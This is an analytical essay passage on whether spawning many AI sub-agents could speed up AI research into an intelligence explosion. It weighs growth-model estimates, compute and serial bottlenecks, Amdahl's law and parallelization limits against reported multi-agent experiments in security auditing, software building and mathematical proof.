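The estimates of λ and β come from periods when people did the research. The method uses the fact that in steady growth, the rate δ L^λ A^(−β) in Jones's equation stays constant, so the growth in researchers must offset the growing difficulty. That happens only if A grows λ/β times as fast as L. If software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, then λ/β is above 1, and the loop would accelerate once software supplied the effort.

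For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers in the field to measure effort, it estimated λ/β at 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought collects Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. For algorithms in general, Forethought compares a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. That implies a ratio of 4, though Forethought warns against giving the figure much weight.

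Forethought then adjusts its estimate of λ/β upwards. Gains from fine-tuning and from the software around a model multiply gains in training, which might as much as double the ratio. New abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, might plausibly double it again. Forethought's best guess for λ/β is roughly 1 to 4.

The upper end of that range depends heavily on the adjustments, which are guesses, and the underlying data are thin. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that detailed records of software progress over time are rare. Computer chess is an exception because of the Stockfish program, and it is also the one field on the list with a central estimate below 1. Forethought reasonably considers chess less relevant to frontier AI than image recognition, but the image-recognition figure measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas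 A in the equation is about the compute needed to run one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds a substantial probability that the ratio is above 1 in several fields, including language models, but considers the data weak and the models behind the estimates misspecified.

Past growth was also fairly steady, whereas starting ten thousand agents in an afternoon would be a sudden change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside steady growth among the things economists still have to measure. Ord warns more generally that if the true relationship isn't a simple power of A, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion, though a ratio above 1 is still some evidence for one.

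The historical method is also harder to apply to spawning, because it gives only the ratio λ/β, while the one-time gain from extra agents depends on λ alone. With a ratio of 1.4, for example, a hundred times as much labour makes progress 25 times as fast if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, but less than 4 times as fast if λ is 0.28 and β is 0.2.

### Experiments need chips too

So far labour has been the only input to research in the equations. But AI researchers also train models to test their ideas, and these experiments need compute, which extra agents don't supply. Compute grew quickly during the years the estimates are based on. Some of the progress that the method attributes to researchers may therefore have come from hardware, and that progress might stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

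How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Let E be the compute available for experiments and L the research labour, both starting at 1. If the two are poor substitutes, the pace of research might be 2/(1/E + 1/L). Multiplying labour by 100 while compute stays fixed then raises the pace from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it past 2. If they are good substitutes, the pace might be ((√E + √L)/2)², and the same increase in labour makes research about 30 times as fast.

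If a company's supply of chips is fixed, its agents and experiments also compete for compute. Suppose each uses half of the compute, and the company moves half of the experiments' share to the agents so that it can run 50% more of them. Under the poor-substitutes formula, its research slows by a quarter.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got conflicting results from two versions of their model, so the labs' history doesn't yet settle the question.

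Forethought's main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many, so E rises along with L. In both of the formulas above, doubling E and L together doubles the pace. The feedback through A could therefore continue even where adding agents does almost nothing. This reply is weaker if the informative experiments have to be as large as the newest models, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to make those models bigger.

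Forethought also expects agents to get more out of each experiment. They could catch bugs before a run starts, choose more informative tests, and stop a run once the result is clear. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. Work on prompts, or on the software around a model, also needs little compute. But these workarounds take effort that researchers with plenty of chips could put into something else. Past researchers may also have relied on easy ideas that appeared at each new scale of hardware, and fixed hardware would not provide more of them. Taking all this into account, Forethought lowers its guess for λ/β from 1–4 to about 0.5–2, and the threshold is well inside that range.

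In practice the stock of chips won't stay fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model research in several sectors at once, so better software can help design chips, and higher economic output can pay for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive in their model if these feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produce a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also includes economic feedback in its own condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but leaves estimating that condition to future work.

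## Why some research steps cannot be split among agents

Research steps often have to happen in a certain order. A researcher can't analyse an experiment until it finishes, and often can't choose the next one without seeing the result. Extra chips and agents don't remove this dependence, so even at a company with plenty of both, research may speed up much less than the growth equation implies.

### Amdahl's law

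Computer engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to speed up programs by adding processors, and they describe it with Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project would take one agent 100 days. Five of those days are serial, meaning that the steps must follow one another, and any number of agents can share the other 95 days of work. With 100 agents, the shared part takes just under a day and the whole project takes 5.95 days, so it runs about 17 times as fast. With 1,000 agents, it takes about 5.1 days and runs about 19.6 times as fast. The serial steps take five days however many agents there are, so the project can't run more than 20 times as fast.

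If s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence and N is the number of agents, the speedup is 1/(s + (1 − s)/N), and its upper limit is 1/s.

| Serial share | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 7 times | 17 times | 19.6 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 4.98 times | 5 times |

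The same arithmetic applies to any step that AI leaves as slow as before, whatever the reason. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science as a whole, where the slow steps include peer review. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole gets only about 65% faster. Duraisamy admits this is simplistic, since it assumes the bottlenecks stay as they are. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) uses Amdahl's law to interpret a study of three generations of AI coding tools, in which gains were large on single tasks but smaller at stages closer to finished software.

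Amdahl's law is also strict in treating every step as indispensable. Researchers can sometimes make up for a slow step by doing more of something else, for example by thinking harder about which experiment to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this in a model where AI can do a share α of research tasks and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed

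L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the amount of human labour and σ, which lies between 0 and 1 here, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. When σ is close to zero, this is the same limit as Amdahl's, so automating 90% of tasks raises capacity at most tenfold. When σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold. Automating 99% of tasks raises those two limits to a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. A company that is already near its limit would therefore gain almost nothing from another thousand sub-agents, but might gain a lot from an agent that could take over one more kind of task.

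In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) names three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Spawning sub-agents mainly affects how productive AI is at the tasks it does.

Bottlenecks that consist of human work could disappear as AI takes over more tasks, and Davidson and colleagues rely on this when they find that explosive growth survives bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But steps that depend on one another remain even when AI does everything. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation a problem needs, to describe problems that are "inherently serial". These include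 many physical simulations, where a program can't work out the state of a system at one moment until it has the state at the moment before. Liu and colleagues put some mathematical reasoning and decision-making in the same category. AI research contains all three kinds of work, but that doesn't tell us how much of it is serial.

### A limit on how many researchers are useful

Charles Jones's equation accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, but it puts no limit on what a large enough team can do. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the engineers at a robot factory would need a year to double its productivity. The equation implies that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. Trammell uses a factory like this to argue that the standard models can't be right about very large teams. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity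 in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate enough simulator of the production line would help, since the engineers could then test many changes at once.

Trammell therefore adds a second input to research, parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people or agents divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Progress depends on whichever input is scarcer. In Jones's equation, min(L, P) would replace L, where P is the most labour that current tools can put to use. If a company has 100,000 agents but can use only 10,000 of them productively, the other 90,000 add nothing. P resembles the upper limit in Amdahl's law, except that better tools can raise it.

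Historical estimates of λ/β can't show this limit if researchers never reached it. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter constraint. That could change if AI suddenly supplied far more research labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a similar objection to using Jones's equation far outside the conditions it was fitted to.

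Once AI has automated research, the path of progress depends on how fast parallelization technology, P, improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as research labour, the standard result holds and progress can explode. If P grows more slowly than research labour but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

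We can roughly estimate how much this matters using the accelerating example from the previous section, where λ was 0.75, β was 0.25 and the first doubling of efficiency took 12 months. Suppose the company starts with exactly as many agents as it can use. Each time efficiency doubles, the company's chips can run twice as many agents, but the extra agents only help to the extent that P has also risen. The first doubling takes 12 months in every case in the table.

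| Rise in P each time efficiency doubles | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 59% | 0.84 | 5.2 years |
| 26% | 1 | 10 years |
| None | 1.19 | 25 years |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. In the last, the company's tools never improve, so the effect is the same as having a fixed research staff. The same λ and β can thus lead to an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown. In Trammell's model, a λ/β below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a λ/β above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. Forethought's best guess of 0.5 to 2 already left open whether an explosion would occur, and Trammell's argument adds a further condition for values above 1.

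Trammell gives two reasons why P is limited in AI research. First, experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that some of their computations must wait for earlier ones. Training, for example, updates a model's weights many times in sequence, and each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. Second, thinking needs coordination. A million agents are useful only if they come up with different plans, learn from one another's results, divide the promising directions sensibly among themselves and combine what they find.

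Trammell shows why researchers cannot avoid the problem by using more chips to try everything at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers have to choose a tiny fraction of the possibilities to try, and early results are often their best guide to which ones.

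Nobody knows how large P is now or how fast it could rise, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied. One proposed experiment would give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some point, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or be slowed down by coordination. Researchers could then measure how many more agents could contribute usefully with better coordination tools.

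The experiment would have to distinguish poor coordination from harder problems, because a larger group uses up the easy ideas sooner. If 100 agents make less than ten times as much progress as 10 agents in the same time, either could be the cause. Comparing 100 agents working for 10 days with 10 agents working for 100 days would help, since both groups put in the same total effort. Any shortfall in the larger group would then result from working in parallel.

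Trammell's underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests looking at the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently, researchers could have found them all at the same time. If many help only when combined with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence. Studying this history would be cheaper than running thousands of agents, but NanoGPT is so small that its history may not be a good guide to research on frontier models.

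### How long each round takes

Ord reaches a related conclusion by looking at the generation time, which is how long one pass through the self-improvement loop takes. In Jones's equation, every gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, for example, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second. In AI development, a loop can take seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for better training methods, and decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips.

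Ord's model keeps track of each round separately. Let T_n be the length of the nth round, A_n the AI's capability after it, and ΔA_n the gain from one round to the next. The model asks when capability would have a singularity, which here just means a vertical asymptote, a date before which capability rises past every finite level. Ord's singularity theorem is:

A(t) has a singularity if and only if ΣT_n converges and ΣΔA_n diverges to +∞.

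A process can have an asymptote only if the lengths of all its rounds add up to a finite time and its gains add up to more than any finite amount. Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition.

Suppose every round takes six months, so that twenty rounds fit into the first decade. Each gain is finite, however large, so capability is still finite after twenty rounds and at any later date. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never go below some minimum length. But if the rounds take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months. Adding the same small amount of capability each round would then be enough to pass any level within the year.

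The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. If AI did the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would halve the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Ord points out that, in practice, making computers faster has taken more and more labour and capital, and that there are limits to how quickly a new generation of chips can be produced.

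Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the Zeno condition. If the nth round takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and so on), the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains. But a million of these rounds would take only a little over seven years, so whether a curve has an asymptote is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous.

Growth can also be extremely fast when the generation time stays fixed. Suppose an AI starts with a capability of 2 on some scale, and each six-month generation squares it. Capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after two years, and reaches about 18 billion billion after three. This is far faster than exponential growth, though capability never becomes infinite at a finite date. The doubling time falls from six months in the first generation to three in the second and one and a half in the third, so someone tracking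 only doubling times might wrongly think that a singularity was coming. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Progress would speed up while generations were getting shorter, then settle into a faster exponential if each generation kept multiplying capability by the same amount, and eventually level off. A minimum generation time rules out reaching infinite capability in a finite time, but by itself it gives people little protection. Suppose capability doubles each generation, and generations take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. After two years, 16 generations would have raised capability about 65,000-fold, compared with 16-fold if every generation had taken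 six months.

### How far sub-agents could shorten a round

Ord's argument and Amdahl's law together suggest that sub-agents could shorten the generation time, but only to the length of a round's serial part. This is an inference, not a measured result. Suppose that a six-month round consists of three months of work that agents can share, one month of experiments that depend on each other, and two months of final training and testing. An unlimited supply of sub-agents would cut the round to three months. Later rounds would also take three months unless something else changed, so the company would have doubled its pace only once.

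More agents could also make each round more productive without shortening it, for instance by testing a thousand ideas instead of ten. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this because it applies to a job of fixed size. By Ord's theorem, larger gains per round can't produce an asymptote as long as each round takes some minimum time, but they could still make growth faster than exponential.

The serial part has to be shortened by other methods, and training is an obvious target. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress. It starts from a rough estimate that, once AI does all the research, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training also has to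 take half as long. A developer can achieve this with one more doubling of efficiency, by training an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. The loop then needs six doublings of efficiency to double its pace, so progress still accelerates, but each doubling of pace takes about 20% longer.

That estimate assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. If full automation comes suddenly, retraining matters more. Forethought's simple spreadsheet models calculate the time until capability becomes infinite, which is not meant literally but allows a comparison. In one case this takes 5 months without retraining, 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days. In the most extreme case shown, the times are 1.3, 4.6 and 3.2 months. Even with retraining, progress in these models could be too fast for governments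 to respond.

The 20% figure also depends on running enough of the training in parallel. Forethought warns that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more, and serial depth is a reason to take that warning seriously.

Epoch AI estimates, from 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be a poor investment, because a developer who waits can start with better algorithms and chips. The length of a run is therefore partly an economic choice. Developers who cared more about speed could use more chips for less time or train a smaller model, so a round of self-improvement could probably be shorter than current training times suggest.

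Some improvements don't require a new model. Forethought mentions better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model, and thinks these could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. Sub-agents would be especially useful here because many of the tests are short. Ord doubts that such improvements would get far by themselves. An agent that keeps redesigning the software around it while its weights stay the same may make some gains, but they will probably soon run out.

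The hardware loop is at the other extreme. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to planning and construction. If recent growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would be built around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Sub-agents could help with designs and paperwork, but they would still have to wait for factories and construction crews.

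### How AI could raise the limits

Agents have some advantages over people when working in large numbers. Trammell points out that new copies can start with identical weights and context, and can share code, experiment logs and results in a form that other agents can use directly. A human researcher needs years of education and then time to learn how a project works. Replacing people with agents could therefore cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, though copies that think alike may waste part of that increase by pursuing the same ideas.

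A company with enough agents to use the higher limit would get a one-time speedup in its research, much as it would from putting idle chips to use. If the number of agents then kept growing faster than P, the company would reach the limit again.

Agents could also try to raise the limit directly by building better simulators, finding ways to split a large experiment into independent pieces, or training orchestrators that divide up tasks more sensibly. Trammell agrees that research can raise the limit, but points out that this research faces the same constraints as any other. Early improvements may be easy because teams of agents are so new, and later ones may be much harder. For the standard result in the table above to hold, P would have to double every time efficiency doubled.

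Agents can also speed up a chain of dependent steps without working in parallel. Suppose a project needs fifty experiments in sequence. Each takes an hour to run, and a human researcher needs eight hours to interpret the result and plan the next, so the project takes 450 working hours. A single agent that needs only ten minutes between experiments would finish in about 58 hours. Adding sub-agents couldn't bring the total below 50 hours, because the experiments would still have to run one after another.

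Choosing better experiments could reduce even those 50 hours, because a researcher may need fewer experiments if each is more informative. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill in AI systems and compares them with human experts. In the researchers' forecasts, better choices produce more progress per unit of experimental compute, which is separate from getting more research work out of the compute that runs the agents. The forecasts assume that the skill improves as fast in frontier research as it does on the test. Using less experimental compute wouldn't necessarily mean fewer sequential steps. But if better judgement does shorten the sequence, it could reduce the generation time in a way that adding more equally able agents could not.

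## What teams of agents have gained in tests

A team of agents can finish a job sooner than one agent, explore more ideas, or solve a problem that a lone agent would fail at however long it worked. Working faster shortens the part of each research round that agents can share, and exploring more ideas lets a company test more of them per round. Solving harder problems would matter most, because running more copies of a model could then partly make up for not having a better one. Few published tests separate these effects cleanly, since many change the model, the instructions or the total amount of computing along with the number of agents.

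### Splitting a fixed budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared lone agents with teams across 180 configurations. To hold the amount of computing fixed, they gave both the same total number of tokens, along with the same tools and similar prompts. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the four benchmarks covered financial analysis, web search, planning in a game, and office tasks. The teams differed in who could talk to whom. Independent agents worked separately, and the system pooled their answers. Centralized teams had an orchestrator that handed out work and reviewed it, decentralized teams exchanged messages as equals, and hybrid teams did both.

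The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, centralized teams scored 80.9% higher than a lone agent in relative terms, so a score of 40% would become about 72%. On the planning game, where each move has to fit with the ones before it, every team design did worse than a lone agent, by 39% to 70%. Decentralized teams gained 9.2% on web search, where centralized teams gained almost nothing. Even the best team design made only a modest difference on average across the four benchmarks, such as a gain of 8.7% in one comparison and a loss of 4.6% in another.

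The fixed budget explains much of this pattern. If four agents share the tokens that one agent would have had, each gets a quarter, and they use some of that on messages. The messages are summaries, so each agent gets only part of what the others have learned. This hurts performance little when the parts of a task are unrelated, but a lot when each step depends on the details of the previous one.

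Mistakes also spread in teams. Kim and colleagues calculate that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 compared with a lone agent, because nothing caught one agent's mistakes before they reached the final answer. With an orchestrator reviewing the work, the factor was 4.4. Neither number can be a ratio of failed tasks, since an agent that fails half of its tasks can at most fail twice as many. Still, they suggest that a team without a reviewer is risky.

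Teams gained little, or lost ground, on tasks where a lone agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Such tasks leave less room for improvement, while coordination still uses tokens. Teams may remain useful as models improve, because a better model also brings harder tasks within reach, and on those it may again fail more often than it succeeds. The models in the study date from 2025, and more recent ones coordinate better. The threshold also comes from a statistical model that explains only about half of the variation in performance, though it did predict the best design for 87% of the configurations that weren't used to fit it.

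*Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google Research's summary of the study, concludes that the gains from adding agents often reach a limit. A company whose chips are already busy can reasonably expect this, but one with idle chips can give each new agent its own tokens.

### Searching more widely

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test in which teams of agents got more tokens than agents working alone. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and gave them the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. The agents working alone were each assigned a section of code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and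 the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

The team found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3 for the independent agents, but much of the difference comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the independent agents to stay within the core code of each project, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside it. In the core code alone, the team found about 133 flaws, or 5 per million tokens. Anthropic regards the two methods as comparable on that measure. The team may have been somewhat more efficient, since it spent some of its tokens searching outside the core code, but the independent agents found too few flaws for a precise comparison.

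The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about the effect of searching broadly. The coordinating agents could go wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and they built their own tools and began to specialize. They kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and the independent agents found 9 that the team missed, even though the team used four times as many tokens. The experiment can't show how much the forum helped, because the team had both the forum and the freedom to search anywhere. A third group with that freedom but no forum would have separated the two effects.

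### Sharing discoveries

In September, *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested communication more directly by comparing agents that worked independently with agents that could leave notes and results in a shared directory. Nobody assigned the agents roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of k communicating agents succeeded as often as 4k independent ones, and the advantage grew with k.

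If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, 25 independent agents have a 22% chance of solving the problem, and 100 have a 63% chance. If 25 communicating agents do as well as 100 independent ones, communication has nearly tripled their chance of success.

More attempts can't explain everything Park and colleagues found, because one task was impossible for any agent alone but a team solved it reliably. If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any k, so the agents must have built on one another's partial results. This is some of the best evidence that teams can solve harder problems as well as work faster. The teams were small, though, and the largest, with 33 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved only about 8% of the benchmark's tasks.

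Two other tests are closer to research. In one, the agents had to pack shapes made of joined squares as tightly as possible. Four communicating copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922, while the best of four independent copies scored 0.893, just short of the previous record of 0.894. In the other, they had to write the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits accurately. The best human solution took 2,461 bytes. The best of four independent copies of GPT-5.6 Sol needed 3,160 bytes, but four communicating copies wrote a 1,957-byte program that was 99.4% accurate.

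Communication didn't always help. Independent agents could do better when computing was limited, as the results of Kim and colleagues would suggest, or when the agents had no clear measure of progress. Both research-like tests provide such a measure, because an agent can count bytes or measure wasted space within minutes. Progress is also quick to measure in some AI research, such as making a program run faster. But a new training method may take weeks to show whether it works, and the agents could spend that time spreading a bad idea.

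### Putting the work together

In a search for flaws, one agent's failure doesn't break another agent's work, but in a large program it can, because the parts depend on one another and keep changing. To test how agents handle this, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tried three ways of organizing the teams, including one with a chief executive, and found that the choice made little difference.

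All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling interfaces. To compare how the agents worked, Anthropic measured the fraction of proposed changes that they merged into the main version of the game, and the share of each agent's files that other agents had written. With the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the merged fraction fell steeply as teams grew. Eighty copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared files and merged its work.

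These measures show whether agents can combine their work, but not whether that work is useful. They do show that the loss from adding agents can depend on the model. With the same task and tools, a large team lost much less of its work using Sonnet 5 than using Sonnet 4.6.

Better tools can have a similar effect. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, redesigned its agent teams in 2026. An earlier team had built a web browser that worked but was far from polished. In the new design, planner agents split a goal into smaller and smaller pieces, and worker agents carry them out. To compare the old and new designs, Cursor had each rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, using the same models and the same amount of time. The agents had no access to the internet or to SQLite's code, and they didn't know that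 Cursor would grade the result on a large suite of database queries.

After four hours, the new teams had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old ones between 11% and 77%. All the new teams later reached 100%. The old version's problems were clearest in its run with Grok 4.5, which Cursor's engineers paused before two hours were up because it was getting out of control.

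| Grok 4.5 building SQLite | Old team | New team |
|---|---|---|
| Changes saved in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | More than 70,000 before the pause | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The new team did better, even though the old team made changes about seventy times as fast. Much of the old team's activity was agents overwriting or duplicating one another's work, and it ended up with three separate packages for handling the same query language. Some of the new team's remedies were simple. When two changes conflicted, a neutral third agent merged them. When a file grew so large that all the agents were working in it, an outside agent split it up.

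Cursor's test changed how the agents coordinated but kept the models the same, so it is a good measure of how much coordination matters. It is close to a test of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, and it suggests this technology can still improve a lot within months. But Cursor didn't vary the number of agents systematically, and it graded lone agents on the same task only informally, so the results don't show how much a team adds over a single agent. Lin suspects the benefit comes less from working in parallel than from letting each agent concentrate on either the plan or one small piece of the work.

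In the same experiment, the run that used GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. A run with Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the workers achieved similar quality for $1,339, including $411 for the workers. If much of AI research can be delegated in the same way, a company could afford many more sub-agents than if it used its best model for all of them.

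Coordination seems to be harder when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated groups of users who had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. An orchestrator's sub-agents avoid part of this problem, because they share a task and the orchestrator can settle disputes. That gives a single project some advantage over a collection of rival firms, at least in the use of its agents.

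### A thousand agents, then ten thousand

The largest examples are in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A researcher and dozens of agents had produced it in 11 days, using about 6 billion tokens. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and the work succeeded after Anthropic moved it to a platform that showed them which parts still needed proofs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt, in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers through an ordinary shared database, and no researcher steered them.

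The second attempt was about nine times as fast, but the extra agents were not the only reason. The second team also ran on a newer model and started with 47 intermediate results that the first team had already proved. It wrote a third as many tokens, which could by itself explain a threefold speedup, and its proof was one-seventh as long. The other factor of three came from writing more tokens per hour, which took at least ten times as many agents. Many of them may have been waiting for Lean to check a step, or for one another. This is a result about speed, since the theorem already had a proof and the agents had a list of 60 statements to work through.

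The Navier–Stokes problem, by contrast, was open. Mathematicians did not know whether, under the standard equations of fluid motion, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI reports that its agents proved it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The effort on this problem used about 130 billion tokens, and the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages.

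If one group of 10,000 did all that work, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent about one message for every 48,000 tokens. One agent writing at the same pace would have needed a century to produce as much text. Doing that much work in under four days clearly required a very large team, but the proof may not have needed that much work. OpenAI doesn't report a run with the same model and instructions but fewer agents, so it is impossible to tell whether a thousand agents would have failed, taken a week longer, or finished at about the same time.

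Several other things helped. The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version during the run. Its researchers told some groups to look for a proof that fluids always stay smooth and others to look for a counterexample. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. Most importantly, OpenAI's prompts for Navier–Stokes included the solution to a similar problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours solving that problem.

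People had also done much of the groundwork. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. They could already make a fluid blow up by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved solutions, but the force this required wasn't smooth. The agents had to find a version with a smooth force. Meanwhile, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with several AI models, had solved a related form of the Euler problem.

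The number of agents explains the speed, and it let OpenAI try several versions of the problem and many approaches at once. It is unclear whether a smaller team would have failed. The Euler result suggests that fewer agents might have been enough, because a team one-hundredth the size solved an open problem with the same family of models, though OpenAI had chosen that problem as an easier one. The computing was also expensive for a single result. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that it cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

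### Do the gains run out?

Naam argued in October 2026 that adding agents helps much more with speed than with what he calls intelligence, the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he considers, the gains on hard problems shrink very quickly as teams grow, and may stop altogether. He plots these gains beside those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion. One chart covers up to 100 agents, and another extends the curves to a billion, where the assumed gains are larger by orders of magnitude. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing up those problems. That may not be possible, since some problems in machine learning may not divide well.

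The arithmetic of independent attempts partly supports Naam. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 97% of the time, so ninety more agents would add almost nothing. Nor do extra agents help on problems the model has no chance of solving. They help most on problems the model could solve but rarely does, and a benchmark with few of these will show gains that level off early.

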